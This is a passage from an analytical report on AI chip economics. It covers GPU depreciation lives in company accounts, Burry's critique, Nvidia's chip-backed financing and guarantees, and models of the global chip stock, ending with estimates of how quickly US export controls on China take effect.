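If the system outlasts its assumed life, its later hours cost only power and upkeep. An owner who recovers the price in three years and runs the system for six hasn't paid more for it than one who planned on six from the start. But recovering the price in three years requires customers who will pay enough in that time, and customers pay the market rent whatever the owner has assumed. Running costs of $0.37 an hour, spread over the hours in use, would raise the required price to $1.77 an hour for the six-year plan and $2.76 for the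 three-year plan. One-year H100 contracts averaged about $2.40 an hour in April 2026, which would have been enough only for the six-year plan.

### Useful lives in company accounts

Book depreciation spreads the price in the same way but leaves out the interest. The $40,000 system adds $6,667 a year to its owner's reported expenses over six years, or $13,333 over three. Sean (2026) points out in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that none of the big buyers reports a separate useful life for GPUs, which they group with other servers and networking equipment.

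The table relies mostly on Sean's summary of the companies' latest annual reports. Nebius's figures and CoreWeave's reason come from Yesky's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The Oracle entry is the least precise because it is the range Cooper gives for the largest companies as a group.

| Company | Server life | Latest change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
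| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | January 2025: 6 to 5 years for some equipment | Faster technology development, particularly in AI |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the accounts to June 2026 | – |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the 2025 accounts | – |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025: most equipment to 5.5 years | A review of useful lives |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | Extended in recent years | – |
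| CoreWeave | 6 years | January 2023: 5 to 6 years | Better hardware, software and data-centre design |
| Nebius | 5 years | January 2026: 4 to 5 years | – |

According to filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon extended the useful life of its servers from four years to five in 2022, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion. It extended it to six years in 2024, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. It then returned some servers to five years, which added $1.4 billion in 2025. In late 2024, Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million that quarter, again citing the pace of AI development.

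On the day Amazon shortened the useful lives it assumes for its hardware, Meta lengthened most of its own. Meta (2025) expected this to reduce its depreciation by about $2.9 billion that year. The disagreement could be partly explained by how the two companies use their chips. Amazon rents computing power to customers who can switch to newer hardware, whereas Meta, as Rajgopal notes, doesn't rent its chips out. Meta can move old chips to its own less demanding work.

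When a company changes its estimate of how long hardware will last, the change applies only to future years, which can distort comparisons. Suppose a company has depreciated the $40,000 system for two years on a five-year life, leaving $24,000 in its accounts. If it then switches to a six-year life, it spreads that $24,000 over the remaining four years and charges $6,000 a year. A company that had assumed six years from the start would charge $6,667 a year.

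The assumed life can greatly change the profit or loss a neocloud reports. CoreWeave's depreciation and amortisation came to $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Yesky cites an outside estimate that a five-year life would have added about $240 million to that expense, widening the quarter's operating loss from $49 million to about $290 million. CoreWeave would have had the same amount of cash either way.

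Microsoft's most recent change was to assume that, from July 2026, its data-centre and office buildings last 25 years instead of 15. People sometimes mistake this for a claim about chips. According to CFO Dive, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change reflected the company's operating history and expected use of the buildings. The new figure looks generous given a 2024 Uptime Institute study, cited by ServerNews, that put the average life of a data centre at 11.3 years.

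The change could also affect how much investment Microsoft reports. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that the company's spending forecast accounts for the change's effect on how leases are classified. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole assumed life and now covers 60% of it, so Microsoft is now more likely to treat the lease as ordinary rent instead of capital spending.

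### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), he believes companies have to replace AI hardware every two to three years, while they depreciate it over four to six.

His estimate comes to about $59 billion a year, which is plausible if his premise is right. Shortening the equipment's assumed life from six years to three raises yearly depreciation by a sixth of the purchase price, so the estimate would require about $350 billion of equipment less than three years old. Microsoft alone expected to spend about $175 billion in 2026, including buildings.

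The premise that chips last only three years is much weaker. Customers still rent A100s six years after launch, and the 2026 contract prices for H100s are hard to reconcile with a three-year life. Burry's estimate also concerns when profits are reported, since a company eventually records the full cost of its chips as an expense whichever life it chooses. Assuming too long a life raises profits now and lowers them later, although a company that buys more chips each year can postpone the drop.

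Cooper replies that different useful lives for the same chip don't prove that any company is wrong, because each company estimates its own. He also points to residual values.

Subtracting the expected resale price can remove most of Burry's figure. For $100 billion of chips, the annual depreciation charge is $16.7 billion over a six-year life, or $33.3 billion over a three-year life with no resale value. If the company expected to resell the chips for 45% of their price, the three-year charge would fall to $18.3 billion a year. That resale value is plausible, since National Law Review cites reporting that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. But a company selling all these chips at once would probably get far less for them.

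Burry also calls the long useful lives a common fraud. National Law Review replies that American rules treat a longer life as a revised estimate, which the company must be able to support and auditors can check. Cooper adds that an unrealistic life eventually forces a company to report a loss or higher charges, and cites Amazon's early retirement of equipment to show how such changes become visible.

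Even so, straight-line depreciation over six years probably charges too little in the early years. It writes off 17% of the price in the first year, while the example chip in the value model lost 41%. US accounting rules allow companies to charge more at the start, but companies generally don't.

Cooper's own objection is that American rules let companies group long-lived and short-lived parts together. International rules require a separate life for each significant part, so an airline may depreciate an airframe over a different period from other parts of the plane. As an invented example, suppose $26,000 of the $40,000 system lasts four years and the other $14,000 lasts ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is 6.1 years, which gives about $6,560 of depreciation a year. Depreciating the parts separately gives $7,900. After four years, the grouped accounts would show about $5,400 more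 value than the separate ones, so a company can estimate the average life of its equipment honestly and still record too little depreciation at first.

Rajgopal argues that this dispute can distract investors from whether the chips were worth buying. Suppose the $40,000 system earns $8,000 a year after running costs and lasts exactly six years, as its owner assumed. The owner reports a profit of $1,333 every year, but the return is only about 5.5%, so an owner whose capital costs 10% loses money on the purchase. Accounting rules wouldn't require a write-down, because the American test that Rajgopal describes compares book value with undiscounted future cash flows, and the $48,000 the system will earn exceeds its $40,000 book value.

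He also warns that depreciation may understate what a company must spend to stay competitive. Even if all its old chips still work, it may have to buy new ones because its rivals have them.

### Loans backed by chips

Nvidia (2026) announced on 10 August that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The firms would set up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time, to help Nvidia's customers pay for chips and the infrastructure around them. The agreements were not final. In a separate post, Nvidia says the $500 billion is neither a single fund nor a commitment to any one customer.

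*Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) describes the likely structure of the financing, citing an unnamed person familiar with the plans. A company created for the purpose would borrow money, buy computing hardware and lease it to one of Nvidia's customers. The hardware would serve as collateral, so if the customer stopped paying, the lenders could have it leased to someone else or sold.

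How much lenders will advance depends on how long they expect the hardware to earn money. Suppose the $40,000 system earns a steady $9,000 a year after running costs, and the lender charges 10%.

| Life the lender assumes | Largest loan the income can repay | Cash the buyer must find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $22,400 | $17,600 |
| 4 years | $28,500 | $11,500 |
| 6 years | $39,200 | $800 |
| 8 years | $40,000 (the full price) | None |

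Real lenders would offer less, because rents may fall and lenders want a margin for error. But a buyer with $1 billion in cash could buy about 57,000 systems if lenders assumed three years, and 87,000 if they assumed four.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that chips last much longer. According to Yesky, he told an interviewer in October 2026 that chips once expected to last four years might last eight or more, and that Nvidia had designed the Rubin generation to last seven to eight. Nvidia points to A100s that customers have booked for years to come. Mint reports that the company also cites Barkr, which values AI hardware for lenders and found that the newest GB300 racks could have a useful life of nine to ten years.

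Some banks and credit investors assume AI chips have a useful life of only three to four years, according to Mint, partly because they have little history to go on. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) concludes that banks and investors seem to value the chips less than Nvidia does.

Huang and the lenders could both be right, because a chip can run for many years after it has earned most of its money. In the earlier example where rents fall 28% a year, the chip runs for 5.2 years, but a lender who counted only the first three would still account for more than 90% of its value. The lenders' assumption looks too cautious only if rents hold up as well as they did in 2026.

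Huang also says a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year. At the same ratio, the $40,000 system would bring in $32,000 a year. If lenders believed such income was typical and would last, even a three-year loan could cover the full price, and few buyers would need help from Nvidia.

### When the seller guarantees the resale price

To reassure lenders, Nvidia may offer what it calls residual-value support for up to 25% of an opportunity, decided project by project. According to Insider.gr's *Η αγορά ομολόγων ανησυχεί για «κρυφές» εγγυήσεις πιστώσεων ύψους 70 δισ. δολαρίων*, which relays a Bloomberg report, if a customer stops paying, lenders with such guarantees usually have the chips leased again or sold first. The guarantor pays only if that doesn't cover the remaining debt.

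Suppose Nvidia guarantees a quarter of the system's price, or $10,000, at the end of a three-year loan. The lender could then advance about $7,500 more, reducing the cash the buyer needs from $17,600 to $10,100. If the customer defaulted at the end of the loan with $10,000 still owed, and the system sold for $4,000, Nvidia would pay the remaining $6,000.

The system might sell for only $4,000 because Nvidia had released something much better. Normally the owner bears that loss, and Nvidia profits from selling the replacement. Under a guarantee, Nvidia has to pay part of the loss whenever a default leaves lenders with outdated chips. This gives Nvidia some reason to keep improving software for old chips, charge more for new ones, or release them more slowly. If all $500 billion were spent on hardware with the full guarantee and every borrower defaulted, a fall in resale prices from 25% to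 15% of the original price would cost Nvidia up to $50 billion.

That assumption is extreme, and Nvidia can't protect old chips by holding back, because rivals would release better ones anyway. Financial Express' *Jensen Huang’s $500 billion Nvidia bet* raises the possibility of cheap Chinese hardware pushing down prices worldwide. The more serious danger for Nvidia is that a collapse in demand for computing power would cause defaults, lower the resale price of chips and reduce sales of new ones at the same time, so Nvidia would owe the most just as its income fell.

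The debt usually shrinks each year as customers pay, so the guarantor's exposure shrinks too. But lenders may insist on larger guarantees than Nvidia first offered. Mint reports that bankers expect stronger guarantees in some deals, and that the chipmaker Broadcom backed more than 80% of a $35 billion arrangement to supply computing power to the AI developer Anthropic. Insider.gr puts the industry's existing guarantees, which don't appear as debt on the guarantors' balance sheets, at about $70 billion.

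Felix Wang, an analyst quoted by Brush and colleagues, says the plan in effect makes Nvidia's products cheaper without much of a price cut. Lowering a buyer's interest rate from 15% to 8%, for instance, cuts the six-year cost of the example system by 18%, as much as an 18% discount would. Wang adds that the plan also makes future demand for chips more sensitive to credit conditions.

### What different buyers pay

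The next table applies the cost formula to different buyers of the same $40,000 system. The interest rates, periods and levels of use are illustrative assumptions, and the table again excludes running costs.

| Buyer | Interest rate | Years to recover the cost | Hours in use | Cost per hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 5% | 6 | 80% | $1.12 |
| Neocloud | 10% | 4 | 80% | $1.80 |
| Neocloud with $10,000 guaranteed | 10% | 4 | 80% | $1.49 |
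| Start-up | 15% | 3 | 60% | $3.33 |
| University | 5% | 6 | 50% | $1.80 |
| Public computing programme | 5% | 6 | 90% | $1.00 |

Hyperscalers can pay for chips with profits from other businesses or borrow against the whole company, so how a lender values a particular chip matters little to them. If they have overestimated how long their chips will stay useful, their reported profits will fall, but they can probably keep buying chips.

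A neocloud's growth depends much more on its lenders. A long contract with a financially strong customer can reassure them even if the chips are weak collateral. CoreWeave got an $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating, which marks it as relatively safe, and Mint reports that the lenders relied heavily on payments Meta had promised. Neoclouds without such customers have the most to gain from Nvidia's guarantees. Once a neocloud has repaid its loans, it pays only for its chips' power and upkeep, which would let it undercut newer rivals.

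Most start-ups would do better to rent. At $3.33 an hour before running costs, owning the system would cost far more than a one-year H100 contract did in April 2026. Renting also leaves the risk of obsolescence with the cloud company, although a start-up that signs a long contract takes on some of that risk. Nvidia says it wants to widen access to capital, but its platforms are for "qualified" customers, and executives told Brush and colleagues that the financing would focus on Nvidia's largest customers. Small start-ups may benefit indirectly if neoclouds buy more chips and rents fall.

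Universities that buy chips with a grant don't need to persuade a lender, and book depreciation has little effect on what they can afford. But they have to find the full price at once and then keep the system busy. In the table, idle hours make a university's cost per hour as high as that of a neocloud borrowing at twice the interest rate. Sharing one cluster among several departments could lower that cost. Universities can also buy older hardware, and would get more of it if large companies replaced their chips early. But if easier credit lets other buyers order more chips while supply is tight, prices could rise, and a fixed grant would then buy fewer chips.

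A public computing programme can combine low-cost government funding with heavy use like that of France's Jean Zay supercomputer. If it used the example system 90% of the time for eight years, the cost would fall from $1.00 to $0.79 an hour. A government would still have to be willing to pay for the whole machine upfront, and users would spend the last few years on hardware several generations old.

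## Modelling the total stock of working chips

The calculations so far cover one chip or one owner's chips. Questions about export controls, monitoring and competition depend on the total computing power in existence, which depends on how many chips companies buy and how long each one lasts.

Next year's stock is this year's surviving chips plus the new ones:

K(t+1) = K(t) × exp(−δ) + N(t)

K(t) is the installed stock at the start of year t, and N(t) is the amount chipmakers add during the year, both in H100-equivalents. The annual failure rate, δ, has a central estimate of 0.05, based on the failure records. If the world starts a year with 10 million H100-equivalents and adds 15 million, 9.5 million of the old ones survive and the year ends with 24.5 million. That total assumes no new chip fails in its first calendar year. Allowing for half a year of failures among the new chips lowers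 it to 24.1 million.

An analyst with evidence about how often owners scrap working chips can add a scrapping rate to the failure rate δ. The two rates are best kept separate, because only scrapping depends on rents.

### Why obsolescence doesn't shrink the stock

A better chip doesn't slow down the H100s already in use. It enters the equation through N, where each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

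Suppose a company owns 1 million H100s, loses 5% of them to failures over a year, and buys 400,000 GB200s, each counted as 2.53 H100-equivalents. It ends the year with about 0.95 million H100-equivalents of old chips and 1.01 million of new ones, for a total of 1.96 million. An analyst who also marks down the H100s by 28% for a year of hardware progress gets 1.70 million, which is 13% too low. The markdown counts the GB200's advantage twice, because the 2.53 figure already includes it.

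An old chip can correctly count for less if the unit changes. In GB200-equivalents, each H100 counts as 0.40 and each GB200 as 1. The company has about 0.78 million GB200-equivalents, which is the same computing power as before.

The double counting is hard to notice while the stock is growing steadily, because the wrong total grows at the same rate as the right one. Marking old chips down by 28% a year makes the stock look 21% smaller than it is when sales grow 3.3-fold a year, and 51% smaller when they grow 1.3-fold.

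### How Epoch AI counts chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's database of chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each chip designer. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported revenue from computing hardware among its chip models, then divides each share by an estimated price. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and estimates the price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for the Ascend 910B chip range from 200,000 to 450,000 units in 2024.

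Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. You et al. had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

The estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. From the size of two large data centres, You and colleagues inferred that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. After Amazon disclosed its own figures, Epoch AI cut the estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, well below the original range (*Changelog*, 2026). Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of Google's computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it now assumed that Google had switched to newer models sooner. An estimate in H100-equivalents can therefore be far off even when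 the estimated number of chips is nearly right.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Errors for different companies may partly cancel out in the world total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would not cancel out, because Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the computing power.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia sales only up to October 2025. Its later essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which estimated how much of the world's computing power the leading AI developers use, put cumulative sales at 20 million by the end of 2025.

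In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. An October 2026 update listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was rapidly increasing H100 sales. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

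These growth rates are for quarterly chip sales, not the total stock, but the stock's growth rate approaches that of sales if sales growth stays steady. If the stock also grew 2.5 times in 2026, cumulative sales would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### How old the stock is

Suppose sales grow at a constant continuous rate g. For growth of 3.3 times a year, g is the natural logarithm of 3.3, or 1.19. Sales t years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gt), and only exp(−δt) of those chips still work. Multiplying the two gives each year's contribution to today's stock. Adding up the contributions of all chips older than t years, then dividing by the whole stock, gives

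share older than t years = exp(−(g + δ)t)

| Growth in sales per year | Failure rate δ | Over 1 year old | Over 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| 3.3 times | 0.05 | 29% | 8% |
| 3.3 times | 0.30 | 22% | 5% |
| 2.5 times | 0 | 40% | 16% |
| 2.5 times | 0.05 | 38% | 14% |
| 2.5 times | 0.30 | 30% | 9% |
| 1.3 times | 0 | 77% | 59% |
| 1.3 times | 0.05 | 73% | 54% |
| 1.3 times | 0.30 | 57% | 32% |

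When the stock of chips grows rapidly, old chips become a small share of it long before they fail. Even if no chip ever broke, chips over five years old would make up only 0.3% of a stock that grew 3.3-fold each year, compared with 27% of one that grew 1.3-fold.

Uncertainty about growth also matters more than uncertainty about failures. Without failures, the share over one year old falls from 37% to 24% as growth rises from 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. If growth is 3.3 times a year, the share falls only from 30% to 28% as the failure rate rises across its plausible range, from 0.02 to 0.09.

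After a sudden slowdown in sales growth, the stock would take several years to approach the values in the bottom rows of the table. If yearly sales had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and then grew by a factor of only 1.3, the stock would still almost double in the following year, because yearly sales would already be large compared with the existing stock. Without failures, 52% of the stock would be over a year old after one year of slower growth and 62% after two, and the share would approach 77% over several more years.

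Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and we can use the same assumptions to estimate how much this matters. Under steady growth, the fraction of all computing power ever sold that still works is g/(g + δ). With growth of 3.3 times a year and a failure rate of 5%, that is 96%, so Epoch AI reasonably calls the effect negligible. At the 30% rate in its own *GATE* model, 80% would remain, which is a noticeable loss but no bigger than some of the errors in the sales estimates. If growth slowed to 1.3 times a year for long enough, only 84% would remain at a 5% failure rate, and 47% at 30%. Epoch AI would then need to model failures and scrapping explicitly.

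### Checking the formula against sales by chip model

We can test the formula against Epoch AI's sales table from January 2026. Its quarterly estimates through September 2025 add up to 16.5 million H100-equivalents, ignoring failures.

| Chips | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total | Part sold over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 5.7 | 35% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 26% | 68% |
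| Google TPUs | 2.8 | 17% | 23% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.5 | 9% | 27% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% | 34% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.6 | 3% | 23% |
| Nvidia H800 and H20 (for China) | 0.3 | 2% | 62% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% | 100% |
| All | 16.5 | 100% | 30% |

The 30% in the last row matches the formula, and the average age of just under ten months is close to its prediction. The table predates the cut to Amazon's Trainium2 figures, but reducing them in proportion lowers the total by only 3% and barely changes the share of older chips.

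Chips over two years old made up 6% of the computing power, compared with the 9% that the formula predicts. The formula assumes steady growth, but the stock grew almost fivefold in the year to September 2024, which reduced the share of older chips.

The table also understates the share of older chips because it has no sales by Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI expects this to make little difference, but those three companies supplied about a quarter of the computing power in the table for the first three months of 2024. If their share had been the same in earlier years, 8% of the stock would be over two years old. Epoch AI thinks their share used to be smaller, so the true figure is probably between 6% and 8%, plus a little for chips that Nvidia and Google sold before 2022.

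Old chips make up a much larger share of the chip count than of total computing power. Of the 19.3 million chips in the table, 47% were over a year old and 12% were over two. The A100 and the A800, its version for China, account for about a million chips but only 2% of the computing power. The share by count is therefore the right measure for plans to inspect or register chips individually.

Chips over two years old made up a small share of the total, but their combined capacity was still about 1 million H100-equivalents before subtracting failures. That is about 60% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

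### Chips that work but aren't running

Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, but owners then need time to install them. Assuming this takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The delay therefore reduces the total by 20%, several times as much as failures would at 5% a year.

The length of the delay is uncertain. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Applying that range to the whole world, with sales growing 2.5 times a year, would leave between 12.6 million and 17.8 million H100-equivalents in operation. When growth slows, a smaller share of chips is waiting to enter operation. At 1.3 times a year, a one-quarter delay leaves only 6% waiting, so operating capacity can keep rising quickly for a while after sales level off.

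Independent evidence of which chips are running covers less than half of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks individual sites, covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026.

A shortage of electricity can also keep working chips switched off. Epoch AI calculates that the chips it had counted by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and data centres typically need about twice the power rating of the chips inside them. Suppose an owner uses all of a 100-megawatt supply to run 68,800 H100s, then receives 20,000 GB200s and no extra power. Running all the GB200s leaves enough electricity for only 40,100 of the H100s. The owner then has working chips equivalent to 119,400 H100s but can run only the equivalent of 90,700. The 28,700 idle H100s still belong in the installed stock, because the owner could sell them or switch them on when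 more power becomes available, but an estimate of how much computing the world can do this year should exclude them.

Chips that have power may still sit idle. If the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were busy 80% of the time, they would do as much work as 12.8 million running constantly. The 80% is an assumption, and the true figure probably differs a lot between a leading AI developer and a university.

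### Peak speed and useful work

Peak speed can understate how much useful work a chip does. Epoch AI counts the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, as 0.15 of an H100, yet lists its price at $12,000, almost half the H100's $25,000. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which would explain part of that price. But inference also depends heavily on memory, so an H20 may do far more than 0.15 times as much inference as an H100.

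Peak speed can also overstate how much old chips contribute, because capacity for AI agents' work has grown faster than computing speed. In Epoch AI's figures for the year to late 2026, capacity for agents' work grew by a factor of 4.6 and computing speed by a factor of 2.6. If no chips failed, the chips in the stock at the start of that year would provide 38% of the computing speed at the end of it, but only 22% of the capacity for agents' work, or somewhat more if better software had made them faster in the meantime.

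## Estimating how quickly export controls take effect

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves a country with the chips it already owns, which fail at perhaps 5% a year. The country falls behind mainly because other countries keep buying new chips.

Suppose the world's stock grows at a continuous rate g, while a country that receives no new chips loses a fraction δ of its own to failures each year. After t years, its share of the world's computing power has shrunk to

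exp(−(g + δ)t)

of what it was, so the share halves every ln(2)/(g + δ) years. The table gives that halving time in months. Growth of 3.3 times a year is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2022, and 2.5 times is its estimate for sales since 2024.

| Growth of world stock per year | No failures | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.09 | δ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
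| 1.3 times | 32 | 27 | 24 | 15 |

At the fastest growth rate, even the 30% failure rate in *GATE* brings the halving forward by only six weeks. If growth slows from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year, the halving comes about two months later. Failures matter only if the rest of the world nearly stops expanding.

How fast a ban works depends on its purpose. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and 5% of chips fail each year, a country that can't get new chips would have 5.5% of its original share after three years, but 86% of its chips would still work. A ban meant to keep a rival behind therefore starts to work within months. A ban meant to stop a country from doing something it already has enough chips for, such as running a particular model, may do little for a decade, since half the chips would still work after 14 years at that failure rate.

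Stockpiling before a ban has a similarly mixed effect. A country that doubles its stock of chips in advance delays the decline in its share by only the time that share takes to halve, which is about nine months at recent growth rates. But it can do twice as much computing for as long as the chips last.

### US controls on China

The United States aims its controls mainly at China, but has never cut China off completely. The dates below come mostly from Epoch AI's chip-smuggling study *Diversion and resale* (2026), Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

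| Date | US action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Bars the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which pass data between chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Stops testing connection speed and tests computing performance relative to chip area | The A800 and H800 fall under the ban, and Nvidia brings out the much slower H20 in 2024 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
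| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Reviews applications to sell the H200 case by case | Few chips arrive for months |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese firms | Nvidia has already stopped shipping the H200 to China |

Analysts shouldn't count export licences towards a country's chip stock, because the licensed chips may not have been delivered. By May 2026, the US had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes official records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked as approved but not shipped.

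Some chips did arrive later. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 92,000 chips at the H100's price of $26,000. Nvidia may not have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported 600,000 may be wrong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before then.

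### Adding the chips that get through

A country can hold its share only if its stock grows as fast as the world's. If the world's stock multiplies by 2.5 each year and 5% of chips fail, the country has to add about 1.55 H100-equivalents during the year for each one it had at the start. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would have needed almost 3 million more in 2026 to hold its share.

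China's largest domestic supplier, Huawei, can't make nearly that many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia supplies 60% of them, Huawei would supply at most 0.7 million.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI adds up the chips named in indictments and news investigations, discounts claims that may be false, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. It then combines this with a second estimate based on the number of Chinese resellers and how much each sells. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of all the computing power in China. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025.

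The next table applies the stock equation to China for one year, adding one source of chips at a time. The last column assumes each source grows at the same rate as China's stock.

| Chips China receives | Share after one year, compared with the start | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 9 months |
| 0.7 million from Huawei | 53% | 13 months |
| Also 0.48 million smuggled | 63% | 18 months |
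| Also the 0.6 million H200s in Hong Kong | 76% | 30 months |

Controls with these leaks would still reduce China's share, but two or three times more slowly than a complete cut-off would. The table leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, so the true decline is probably slower than the table shows.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest input. Across Epoch AI's range for 2025, the result in the third row varies from 57% to 80%. Raising the failure rate from 2% to 9% only lowers that result from 64% to 61%. Better evidence about smuggling would improve the forecast much more than better evidence about how long chips last.

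China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. An earlier estimate of smuggling by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was about a third lower than Epoch AI's for 2024, mostly because the center assumed that more of the smuggled chips were A100s.

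Huawei's output could grow even as it falls further behind Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year until then, that 1% would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes now.

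### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China, by renting them in data centres abroad. From October 2023, the US barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't expressly mention renting, and data centres in South-east Asia grew quickly to serve Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

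ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The study estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented abroad, and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. The first estimate implies 3.6 million in China itself, well above the 3.0 million in the third row of the table, perhaps because the institute counted more domestic or imported chips.

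Under the institute's forecast, China's share would fall to 77% of its starting level if the world's stock grew 2.5-fold over the same period. It would fall to 52% of that level if China had no rented chips at the end of 2027.

The November 2026 rule tries to cut off this supply. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100s. Operators already providing more than that have 90 days to get a licence. If the US refuses most of those licences, China could lose as much computing power in three months as it would lose to chip failures over years. The chips would also become available to China's rivals, as happened when Asian neoclouds started looking for American customers.

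Some renting will probably continue. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. That would be adequate for much inference work but a poor way to train a large model.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives more direct evidence of what China can build with its own chips. It estimates the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

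Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI estimated the number and type of chips at the site. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electrical power. It then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To check its power estimate, Epoch AI compared it with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

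Epoch AI looked for signs such as spinning fans and parked cars to decide when a building had started operating. These are reasonable clues, but satellite images can't show how many racks are full or how busy the chips are. This also makes the estimate of computing power less certain than the estimate of electrical power.

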